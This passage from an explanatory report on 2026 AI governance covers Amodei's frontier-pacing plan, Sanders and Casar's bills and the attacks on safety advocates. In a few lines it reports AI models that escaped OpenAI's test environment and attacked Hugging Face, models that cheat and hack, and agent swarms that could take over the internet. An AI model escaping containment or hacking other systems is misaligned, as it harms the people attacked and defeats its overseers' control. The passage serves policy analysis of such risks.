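Amodei's November essay turned the plan into an outline for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he opposed broad pre-emption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same matter. He also thought a company that obeyed the law should still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

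In the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that a week later he said he would support a pause if it was global, verifiable and included China. The two statements are compatible if he thinks such a pause is very unlikely. It would remove his fear that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, but not his other objection, that a pause gives up great benefits.

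### What the other executives agreed to

Altman gave the most concrete support, calling independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and saying "we will do the same". *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reported that Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right". Musk did not promise that xAI would do anything. His record suggests caution about such endorsements, because he signed the 2023 letter and launched xAI the same year. Grech observed on 17 September that neither man had defended the idea since Trump rejected it.

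Hassabis thought the details needed refining but that the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). In October he sounded less keen on the laws such a plan might need. 程's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026) summarises in Chinese an interview in which he told the Wall Street Journal that regulating something people do not yet fully understand would be completely wrong, and that bad regulation does more harm than none. Sunak had made nearly the same argument in 2023. Hassabis could still favour a voluntary agreement between companies, but Amodei had warned that some forms of coordination would need government support.

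Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, supported independent evaluators but said nothing in favour of going slower in the remarks White quoted. He wanted companies to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI", and said a "handful of entities" could not be allowed to control it. Microsoft sells AI to other businesses, so he had a commercial reason to emphasise adoption. But a slowdown agreed between a few large companies would indeed give them a good deal of control.

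### Sanders's bills

In March 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, announced a bill for a moratorium on data centres. Sanders's office called the moratorium "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June. Her office described it in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) as a "temporary prohibition on the construction of new data centers", and on expanding existing ones, until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation.

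The conditions for lifting the moratorium go well beyond safety. Under the text of Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, Congress would have to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
- workers share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent AI from displacing them;
- new data centres do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies;
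- the communities affected can reject a data centre;
- the sites create union jobs.

Only the requirement for federal approval has much to do with losing control of AI. If researchers solved the alignment problem, builders would still have to wait for Congress to settle wages and electricity prices. The definition of an AI data centre is also broad, covering sites that develop or run AI models "at scale" and any site above 20 megawatts that has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI chips. A large scientific computing centre might therefore count even if it did no AI work.

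To stop companies from building abroad instead, Sanders's bill would ban exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. That could work while the rest of the world depends on American chips, but few if any countries have such laws, so the ban would apply to allies as well as rivals.

The bill lists Hassabis and Amodei among the leaders who have called for "reasonable pauses". But in the statements it cites, Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had also paused, and Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Sanders's moratorium would begin on the day it became law, whatever other countries did.

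His second bill, unveiled on 23 September with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, deals with AI systems directly. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill would pause advanced AI development at least until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. Superintelligence would remain illegal. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the ban as drawing a line at one type of AI, but the temporary pause would affect far more of companies' current work.

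The bill counts a system as superintelligent if it exceeds human cognitive ability, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first test is vague because it doesn't specify which abilities matter, and computers have beaten people at chess for decades. The second test describes the danger better, but regulators might not know that a system meets it until someone has built the system. The pause would give the new department time to work on this problem. Requiring approval before deployment would not solve it, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

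Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, had signed a statement calling for a more flexible prohibition, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely, and "strong public buy-in". Sanders quotes the statement in his moratorium bill, but he and Casar set no such condition for ending their ban.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the September bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Their support did little for the bill's chances, which Cappelletti rated as slim in a Republican-controlled Congress. The Associated Press had given a similar assessment of the moratorium in March, in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Still, Jeffries's call for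 immediate action to slow AI development suggests that the Democratic leadership had adopted the aim of these bills, if not the bills themselves.

Leaders in other countries, such as Stubb and Albanese, mostly asked for rules but not for slower AI development. A government with no frontier developers of its own may worry about losing access to foreign models if it tries to slow their development.

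### Whether oversight is falling behind

The argument for slowing down depends on four claims: that AI's capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to oversee them, that people would use the extra time well, that outsiders could check whether anyone had slowed down, and that the reduction in danger would outweigh the harm from delay.

There is good evidence that oversight is inadequate. OpenAI could not keep its own models inside a test environment, and Australia's government learned of a break-in three months late. It is harder to show that oversight is falling further behind. Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer, and the AI Security Institute also saw evidence of faster development. Employees of competing companies who signed the July statement also saw a real risk of losing the ability to understand or control the systems they were building.

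A sceptic could argue that people also called development too fast in 2023, and no catastrophe followed. Amodei can reply that he did not support a pause then and that models have since gained new abilities, including breaking into other companies' computers. A better objection is that governments could speed up oversight instead of slowing down AI, by hiring more testers and paying for more safety research. That would help a good deal and be easier to agree on. But evaluators cannot study a model before it exists, and a bigger budget will not give them more time with each model if the gaps between releases keep shrinking.

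### What people would do with the time

A slowdown does not by itself make anyone do safety research. A company could spend the extra year on better products, or store up improvements and use them all at once when the limit ended. More chips would also be available by then, so the next generation of models could be a bigger jump than it would have been otherwise. Amodei's plan partly addresses this, because evaluators inside a company could see what its researchers were working on. A moratorium on data centres would at least stop companies from adding computing power in new buildings.

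If the models of 2023 were too simple for researchers to learn from them how to align those of 2026, as Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies, the models of 2026 may be too simple for researchers to learn how to align a superintelligence. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and researchers can already study real failures because these models cheat and hack. But some failures may appear only in more capable systems.

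One reason to prefer pacing to a long pause is that researchers would meet new failures gradually, with time to study each one, whereas during a pause they would eventually run out of things to learn from existing models. Someone who thinks the next generation of models could already be uncontrollable would prefer the pause, because they would not want anyone to build those models to find out.

### Whether anyone could check

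Construction is the easiest thing to check, because a building that uses 20 megawatts is hard to hide. Sanders's moratorium bill would let the Department of Energy issue subpoenas and carry out inspections, and would require the department to publish quarterly reports on each data centre's water, energy, noise, cooling chemicals and wages. The reports would not have to cover the models that companies train there.

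Checking the rate of progress requires someone inside the company. Amodei compared his evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objected that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. A company could ignore evaluators it had invited in, or ask them to leave. White reported that Anthropic decided, around the time of Amodei's essay, not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, which gives this doubt some support. Karpf's objection would be much weaker if Congress required evaluators and punished companies that obstructed them, as it could under Amodei's November outline.

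Checking on other countries is even harder. The employees admitted in July that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier.

Opponents can also object that enforcement would be intrusive. Few companies can now afford to train a frontier model, so inspectors could focus on those and leave almost everyone else alone. But if chips get cheaper and training methods improve, a small laboratory may one day be able to build a system that now requires an enormous data centre. A government enforcing a permanent ban might then have to monitor universities, start-ups and perhaps individual researchers, who could face long prison sentences. This is a serious problem for Sanders and Casar, but a much smaller one for a slowdown of a year or two, during which the number of possible violators would not grow very much.

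### What delay would cost

Amodei accepts that delay has drawbacks. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. On that timescale, an extra year or two would be a long wait for many patients. Hassabis sees a political drawback as well. According to 程, he told the Wall Street Journal that curing serious diseases would be the best way to win over people who fear AI, so delaying medical advances might also prolong public hostility to the technology.

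Pacing would delay the benefits of AI less than a complete halt would, and it might save time overall. Rao (2026) summarizes the idea in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A serious accident could lead governments to restrict AI far more severely than Amodei proposes, much as several countries turned against nuclear power after reactor accidents. Nobody can say how likely that is, but people who want the benefits of AI quickly have reason to fear it.

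Sanders's view that it is better to be "safe than sorry" is reasonable when caution means giving up fairly little. That is true of a pause that ends when regulators have written their rules, provided that they do write them. A permanent ban sacrifices much more, because it rules out whatever a safe superintelligence could have done for medicine or poverty. Supporters of a permanent ban have to believe that nobody will ever be able to build such a system safely, or trust a later Congress to repeal the ban if somebody can.

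### Who would gain from slower competition

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He thought Amodei was worried about AI, but not enough to delay the share sale.

Whether pacing would protect the leading companies depends on how governments design it. If every developer had to slow down by the same proportion, the leading company would keep its lead. Amodei wrote that developers could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and his critics suspect that he wants to protect that advantage. If the limit applied only to the most capable models, smaller companies could catch up while the leaders waited, and Anthropic would have a lot to lose. Embedded evaluators would burden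 a start-up more than a large company, unless the law exempted small developers.

Competition law is a more immediate obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back their products may be acting as a cartel, even if their aim is safety. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned in June that American antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that Anthropic had also urged regulators to publish guidance on what safety coordination they would allow. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

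Governments could avoid the problem by setting the limits themselves. If a law specified when every frontier developer must test and pause, the companies would not need to agree on anything with each other. Sanders and Casar's bill would give this power to a federal department. They presented it as a way to stop "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" from writing their own rules, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026). Amodei's November outline also relies on legislation, so he and his critics disagree less about who should set the limits than they did in September.

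Amodei and Mowshowitz agree about state laws and liability but disagree about whether Anthropic should be building frontier models at all. Amodei defends this as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and its competitors copy them. He admits that the strategy works best for a leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely, but without a law, only the company would decide whether that was the case.

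## How safety advocates have been portrayed

Karpf and Mowshowitz criticised Amodei's plan, but neither thought he had invented the danger. Trump said the danger was invented, and he and his allies variously said that safety advocates kept talking about it because they were gloomy by nature, wanted to profit from fear, were helping China, or were traitors.

### From "doomer" to "traitor"

"Doomer" is a dismissive label for someone who thinks AI may cause catastrophe. It covers people who put the chance of human extinction at a few per cent as well as people who think it nearly certain. Amodei counts as a doomer under this definition, although he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. The word describes a temperament, so people can use it without saying which prediction they think is wrong. Sacks did take a position on the substance. *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’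 debate* (Lichtenberg, August 2025) reported that Sacks thought people were still in control of AI.

Two months later, Sacks accused Anthropic of acting in bad faith. On 13 October its co-founder Jack Clark had published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", quoted in Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. Clark wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns, according to 404 Media. Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups, Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Clark called the attack "perplexing"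 and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

In November Sacks widened the charge from one company to a network of donors and campaigners, which he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". By January 2026 he was more worried about the public's mood. At the World Economic Forum in Davos he said that Western countries were much less optimistic about AI than others, and he feared that a "fit of pessimism" would lead them to regulate too much. He gave Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centres as an example. He said America could "lose the AI race" if the states passed 1,200 different AI laws, as Bove (2026) reported in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*. Sacks called this a "self-inflicted injury", which accused Americans of a mistake rather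 than bad faith.

Trump was harsher about opponents of data centres. On 31 August he said that communities that turned data centres away would end up "backwards and poor", according to *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers Will End Up ‘Backwards and Poor’* (Herrington, 2026).

When reporters at Doonbeg asked on 13 September whether the AI industry should slow down or be more regulated, Trump first spoke of staying ahead of China, then said guardrails were possible without saying he wanted any. He complained that "very negative forces" were describing "things that won't happen" and "shouldn't be bringing it up", CP24 reported. AFP's *Trump Slams Artificial Intelligence Critics As 'Negative Forces'* (2026) omits "very" from the quotation. Trump did not name these forces. AFP took him to mean people who had asked companies to slow down, which is likely because Amodei had published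 his essay the day before.

Trump had not ruled out guardrails at Doonbeg, but he came close to doing so the next day. In six posts on his social network, Truth Social, he dismissed the idea that AI would destroy humanity as a hoax and called himself "the Hoax Buster", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). In one, he offered himself as the only guardrail AI needed and accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". He alleged "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and wrote that only China was happy about it. He also reminded AI companies of his government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them. He ended with "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!", as quoted in *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own* (Ewall-Wice, 2026).

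Later that day Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, during Huang's on-stage interview in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026) wrote in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump was adding his own grievances to a story that his allies in Silicon Valley already told. The week before, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the alarm was a "psyop", a covert operation to manipulate opinion. They linked it to the coming elections and to the growing threat from open-source AI, presumably a commercial threat to companies such as Anthropic.

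These labels combine four claims that need different evidence.

| Label | The predictions are false | The speakers profit | China benefits | The speakers are disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Doomer" | Implied | No | No | No |
| "Regulatory capture", October 2025 | Implied | Yes | No | No |
| "Fit of pessimism", January 2026 | Implied | No | Yes, by accident | No |
| "Very negative forces", 13 September 2026 | Yes | No | Implied | Perhaps hinted |
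| "SICK conspiracy", 14 September 2026 | Yes | No, regulation would ruin them | Yes | Yes |

### Whether the predictions are false

When Trump called the dangers a hoax, he went further than he had at Doonbeg, because a hoax requires someone who knows that the story is untrue. In the posts that the news agencies quoted, he offered no evidence of this, such as private messages in which Amodei or Altman admitted to not believing their own warnings. He also offered no evidence that the dangers won't happen, such as tests in which advanced models reliably followed their instructions, or a list of warnings that had predicted harm by a certain date and been wrong. He compared the warnings to the investigation of his links with Russia and to climate change, which he also calls hoaxes. That comparison may persuade people who already agree with him on both, but it isn't evidence about AI.

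Trump also denied a different danger from the one Amodei had described. He wrote of robots "marching into our Cities", but Amodei was worried about software agents, which don't need bodies. However, Amodei wrote only that a dangerous swarm of them *could* exist within a year, so even a year without incident would not quite prove him wrong. Advocates of slower development would be more credible if they more often said what would change their minds.

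Some sceptics have made this complaint more carefully than Trump did. Greenfield (2026), in *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats*, agreed that AI raises legitimate concerns but wrote that activists are "short on facts" and cannot explain what the threat is. Some slogans deserve that criticism. He then mocked activists for citing "chatbots that have trouble understanding simple commands" as their example, but that description of AI was badly out of date by 1 October 2026, well after the July attack on Hugging Face.

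Many of the warnings could also be right even if nothing goes wrong. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune in November 2025 that even AI developers see "a few-percent chance" of human extinction. Someone who believes that would agree with Trump that the catastrophe probably won't happen. They disagree with him about whether reducing a risk of a few per cent is worth the downsides.

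### Whether the speakers profit from fear

Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening people to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors. A week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) replied with a counterexample. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

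His statement also weakens the claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the surge of state laws. The company had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but so had nearly every senator, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. If states really might have passed 1,200 laws, as Sacks suggested at Davos, many legislators must have had their own reasons. Amodei said he preferred a single federal standard but had supported California's bill because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

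He also replied, less convincingly, that damaging start-ups would make "no sense" for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them are its customers. But a company could look after start-ups that build apps on its model and still welcome rules that burden start-ups training rival frontier models.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, made a broader case for suspicion in *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (Roytburg, 2026). He argued that regulation can only benefit large AI companies, because they can pay for safety teams, lawyers and compliance staff, and that rules written with a lot of help from OpenAI and Anthropic could become a "moat" around them. "Only" is too strong, because a law can exempt small firms, and a power to block releases would mainly affect the companies with the most advanced models. But Luria's argument does not depend on anyone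 lying, since Amodei could believe his own warnings and still prefer, perhaps without noticing, the safety rules that suit Anthropic.

Vance had a similar worry, telling reporters on 14 September that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier companies begging the government to regulate them, which he compared to a Trojan horse (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). The same day, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The two men can't both be right about the effect. Greed can't explain the leaders' requests if regulation would bankrupt their companies, but it could if regulation would enrich them. Companies have often supported regulation of their own industry. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, backed the 2009 law that put tobacco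 under federal regulation, and its rivals complained that the law would protect its lead.

Sacks's charge about donors is better documented. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traced much of their money to a few donors associated with effective altruism, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports her estimate that they had spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing existential risk from AI. Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, was by far the largest source. It replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also wants AI's benefits.

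A few rich people pay for a large part of the safety movement, and voters are entitled to know that. Weiss-Blatt concluded that the movement is "a top down one". Adelstein thought it was more fragmented, and the organisations on Weiss-Blatt's map include university laboratories and blogs that use similar language without necessarily coordinating. It is odd to accuse the donors of profiting, since they are giving money away. The accusation fits the movement's paid staff better, because an institute that studies catastrophe would struggle to raise money if nobody feared one.

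Sacks also claimed that this money had turned Americans against AI. He pointed out that 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways, including what their media are allowed to report. If donors worried about extinction had shaped American opinion, Americans should worry mostly about extinction, but Adelstein said they worry more about cheating, bias and losing their jobs.

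The simplest financial motive for Anthropic's warnings is its plan to sell shares to the public. The warnings advertise how powerful its models are, and could also give the company a reputation for caution, which may appeal to banks and hospitals. The timing of Amodei's essay was at least convenient, since he published it while the company was preparing the sale.

The timing also fits other explanations. Amodei wrote eight weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and four days after Coxon resigned, so he would probably have had to say something even if Anthropic had no plans to sell shares. The essay did not obviously help the sale either, because investors usually pay for growth and he was asking for less of it. Roytburg reported that on the next trading day Nvidia and other chipmakers fell by more than 3 per cent, while some cybersecurity companies rose by 15 per cent or more. This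 suggests that investors took the possibility of a slowdown seriously, but Anthropic had no public share price from which to judge whether they expected it to gain.

Anthropic's conduct is better evidence than the date of an essay. The company let in outside evaluators, which counts in Amodei's favour, but it also kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute, which counts against him.

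### Whether they serve China

People who connect safety advocates with China may mean that Beijing pays the advocates, spreads their message, or would gain if they succeeded. Bank records or grant agreements could show payment, and traces of coordinated accounts could show that Beijing spreads the message. The claim that China would gain is a prediction about the effects of a slowdown, and it could be true even if the advocates had never spoken to anyone there.

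The best evidence is about the second. According to OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026), the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts in June 2026 that probably originated in China. The users wrote prompts in simplified Chinese, asking for posts in English and Chinese in which they pretended to be Americans from various backgrounds. Some of the posts and comics blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). Another operation criticised Trump's tariffs and spread false claims that hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI found that most of its posts attracted "little or no observable engagement", and Axios reported that neither campaign seemed effective. Because OpenAI itself has an interest in data centres, it would have had little reason to play down a Chinese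 campaign against them.

Republicans drew much larger conclusions. On 4 June members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee claimed "strong evidence" that foreign influence campaigns linked to China were partly responsible for local opposition to data centres, according to *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026). In July Representative Lance Gooden of Texas asked the Justice Department to investigate. His letter (Representative Gooden's office, 2026) cites OpenAI's findings and a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes bitcoin. The institute had noted that Chinese and Russian state media criticise American AI infrastructure while both governments invest heavily in their own. This is good evidence of hypocrisy, but it doesn't show that the criticism persuaded anyone in an American town. In September two more House Republicans,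 Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, asked the tax authorities to examine non-profit organisations that they said the Communist Party was exploiting, according to *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026).

The claims about money are bigger and less clear. In *China Spending Billions to Stop AI, Data Centers in U.S.*, Bond (2026) reported that Sam Lyman, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's head of research, had identified more than $2 billion from "foreign billionaires" in groups that want moratoriums. The headline attributes the spending to China, although foreign billionaires are not the Chinese government. Lyman also described a network of American non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American in Shanghai who, according to Bond, has ties to the Communist Party. If investigators confirmed that Singham's money paid for campaigns against data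 centres, it would be the most direct link of this kind, but it would not be evidence about Amodei or Coxon.

Opposition to data centres has many domestic causes. Republicans lead 55 per cent of it, according to *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* (Collins, 2026). Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, also wanted an investigation, but he granted in a statement that Americans have "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources (Senator Cotton's office, 2026). When a reporter asked Trump in June whether he worried that China was funding the movement, he said no and mentioned "a great meeting with China", according to ThreatCluster, a news aggregator. Even in September he wrote that China was happy about the conspiracy, which is different from saying that China had organised it.

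Critics of Sanders point to two Chinese guests he invited in April to a discussion at the Capitol about AI's dangers. Bond called them "senior Chinese officials", while Greenfield called them professors who had been involved in China's AI governance. If Greenfield is right, they probably knew Chinese policy well and may have repeated it. But Sanders held the event in public, and a politician who wants China to accept limits on AI has to talk to Chinese experts eventually. Trump was due to receive Xi at the White House the week after his posts, and nobody treated that as proof that he worked for Beijing.

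The charge fits Anthropic especially poorly. The company had stopped selling its services to firms under Chinese control, which Amodei said cost it a lot of revenue in the short term. In December 2025 its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, gave a Senate subcommittee testimony titled *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra 2025). China's state media had attacked Amodei's September essay as a plan for containing China.

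The remaining argument is that slower American development would help China, whatever anyone intended. It is the most serious of the three, but it repeats the race argument and has nothing to do with anyone's loyalty. Trump weakened his version by writing that Xi had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, without saying where Xi had announced it, as Stan (2026) notes in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. Two months earlier, in Shanghai, Xi had asked for laws and emergency plans to keep AI under human control.

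### Whether they are disloyal

Trump attacked Amodei by name near the start of the post and warned unnamed traitors at the end. Ewall-Wice connected the two, though Trump did not directly call Amodei a traitor. The US Constitution defines treason as making war on the country or giving its enemies aid and comfort. To support an accusation like Trump's, prosecutors would need evidence of an act such as passing secrets to a hostile state. Publishing an essay that disagrees with the president falls far short of that, and the news agencies quoted no evidence of anything worse.

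The Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a security risk is the nearest thing to an official finding of disloyalty. But a government can think a supplier unreliable, or dislike the conditions it puts on its products, without thinking that it works for an enemy. In 2025, Amodei answered doubts about his loyalty with a statement that mentioned a two-year, $200 million defence agreement and the use of Claude on classified networks. Sacks had complained that the "Doomer Industrial Complex" included former Biden officials. Amodei wrote that Anthropic hired people from both parties and had former Trump officials on an advisory council. These replies show that Anthropic was willing to work with Trump's government in 2025, but they can't settle the later dispute with the Pentagon.

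"Leakers" is the Trump insult most likely to have a practical effect. Governments learn about dangerous AI systems partly from employees who report what they have seen, sometimes against their employer's wishes. An employee who reads that the president has criminal powers and is looking for leakers may keep quiet, even if no prosecutor ever acts. Governments have good reason to punish leaks that do real harm, such as giving a foreign company the details of a model, but in his warning Trump did not distinguish these from a report about a failed safety test.

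### What a motive can and cannot show

Someone who profits from warnings about a danger has a reason to exaggerate it, but that motive does not change how serious the danger is. Even if Amodei wrote his essay entirely to raise Anthropic's share price, that would not affect whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet. Adelstein made the same point about donors when he said that wealthy people agreeing about a serious risk "isn't an argument against it".

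Motives matter when people have to take someone's word. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a company's unreleased model is dangerous, and that the company would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if it was. If the company profits from fear and would also warn 80 per cent of the time about a safe model, a warning should raise the reader's estimate only to about 11 per cent. If it would warn about a safe model just 10 per cent of the time, because false alarms lose it customers, the estimate should rise to 50 per cent. A profit motive can weaken the warning as evidence, but it never brings the estimate below the original 10 per cent, so it can't show that the danger isn't real.

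By this standard, motives matter a lot for Anthropic's claims about models that nobody outside the company has tested. They matter much less for the July attack, which the victim disclosed first and OpenAI then confirmed despite some damage to its reputation. They also matter when politicians write the rules, so a legislator who accepts Amodei's account of the danger should still ask somebody else which companies a law should exempt.

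People who reassure the public about AI have motives too. Huang has called the risks of AI overblown, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), and a slowdown would hurt his company's chip sales. Sacks, a venture capitalist, stepped down as a White House adviser in March 2026 but became co-chair of the president's science and technology council, on which Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also sit, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence. These motives don't make them wrong about AI, but anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his shares should discount Huang's reassurances in the same way.

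### How critics portray supporters of speed

Some critics of the AI industry talk about its supporters much as Trump talks about safety advocates. Sanders said in April that "the richest, most powerful people in the world" were building "a runaway train with no brakes". Hightower (2026), in *The President Goes Bull-Goose Crazy In Support of AI*, wrote that "billionaire profiteers" and "robber barons" were devising a global technocratic order, and described companies that build data centres as invaders. Rahm Emanuel, a former Democratic White House chief of staff, compared AI policy to driving on a wet road with the headlights off, and said that Trump seemed to have "nodded off again".

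Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, wanted to write an article about how AI executives and employees "deserve jail". She also wrote that it is "not okay to be friends with" people who risk humanity's future. Greenfield quoted both remarks to discredit her movement, but they are her words. Many people inside AI companies are trying to make the technology safer, and more than a thousand of them had signed the July statement on pacing. Campaigners who treat them all as criminals will lose some of their most useful allies.

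The wealth of AI's supporters is easier to document than a conspiracy against AI. The men Hightower named are billionaires, and technology leaders raised money for Trump. But rich people are on both sides of the argument between speed and caution. Moskovitz and Tallinn are rich, and they pay for much of the work on AI safety. On 10 September, Hightower put Elon Musk first in his list of the people behind the technocratic order, and within days Musk was supporting Amodei's call for a slower pace.

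A desire for profit does not show that someone is wrong to favour speed, either. Cheaper medicine would be valuable even if the company that developed it made a fortune, and patients who want new treatments quickly are not seeking profit. Sanders's remark about a train with no brakes is better than most because people can check its claim that companies cannot stop their systems when something goes wrong. OpenAI was able to deactivate its prototype in July, though it did so only after the attack.

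The people making these insults also differ in their power to act on them. Hightower has a newsletter and Elmore has a campaign group, while Trump directs the government, which can prosecute people. Sanders falls somewhere in between. Congress would have to pass his September bill before anyone faced its prison terms, and developers would know the rules before they could break them.

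## Where governments' acts differ from their words

On 12 June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market within hours, without the notice developers get when a rule goes through a legislature as a bill. The Trump administration had spent 17 months removing rules on AI, and ten days before the letter Trump had signed an order that disclaimed compulsory licences. Governments that had spoken warmly of rules were retreating from them. The European Union postponed duties it had already passed, Britain did not introduce a bill it had promised, and Australia had dropped its mandatory guardrails.

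### Pre-emption without a statute

Trump's acts match his words best in his opposition to state AI laws, although he had limited success. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of his tax and spending bill. The Senate's version used federal broadband money to put pressure on states. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

That vote mattered because a president cannot pre-empt state law alone. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, but this generally requires a statute or a regulation that a statute authorises. Through an executive order, a president can instruct federal officials to use powers they already have, but cannot cancel a law passed by California or New York.

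Trump's order of 11 December 2025 therefore worked indirectly. The law firm DWT (2025) described the order's aim as "preempting or penalizing burdensome state regulation". Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to list the state laws it found onerous, and agencies to look for grants they could withhold. A lawsuit succeeds only if the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, and a condition on a grant must fit the statute that created the grant. DWT was certain that states would challenge any concrete steps.

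The order also directed White House advisers to ask Congress for a "uniform Federal policy framework". Opponents of an earlier, leaked draft included some Republicans in Congress. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), another law firm, the final version added limits to that request. Congress was to leave some state laws alone, including those on child safety.

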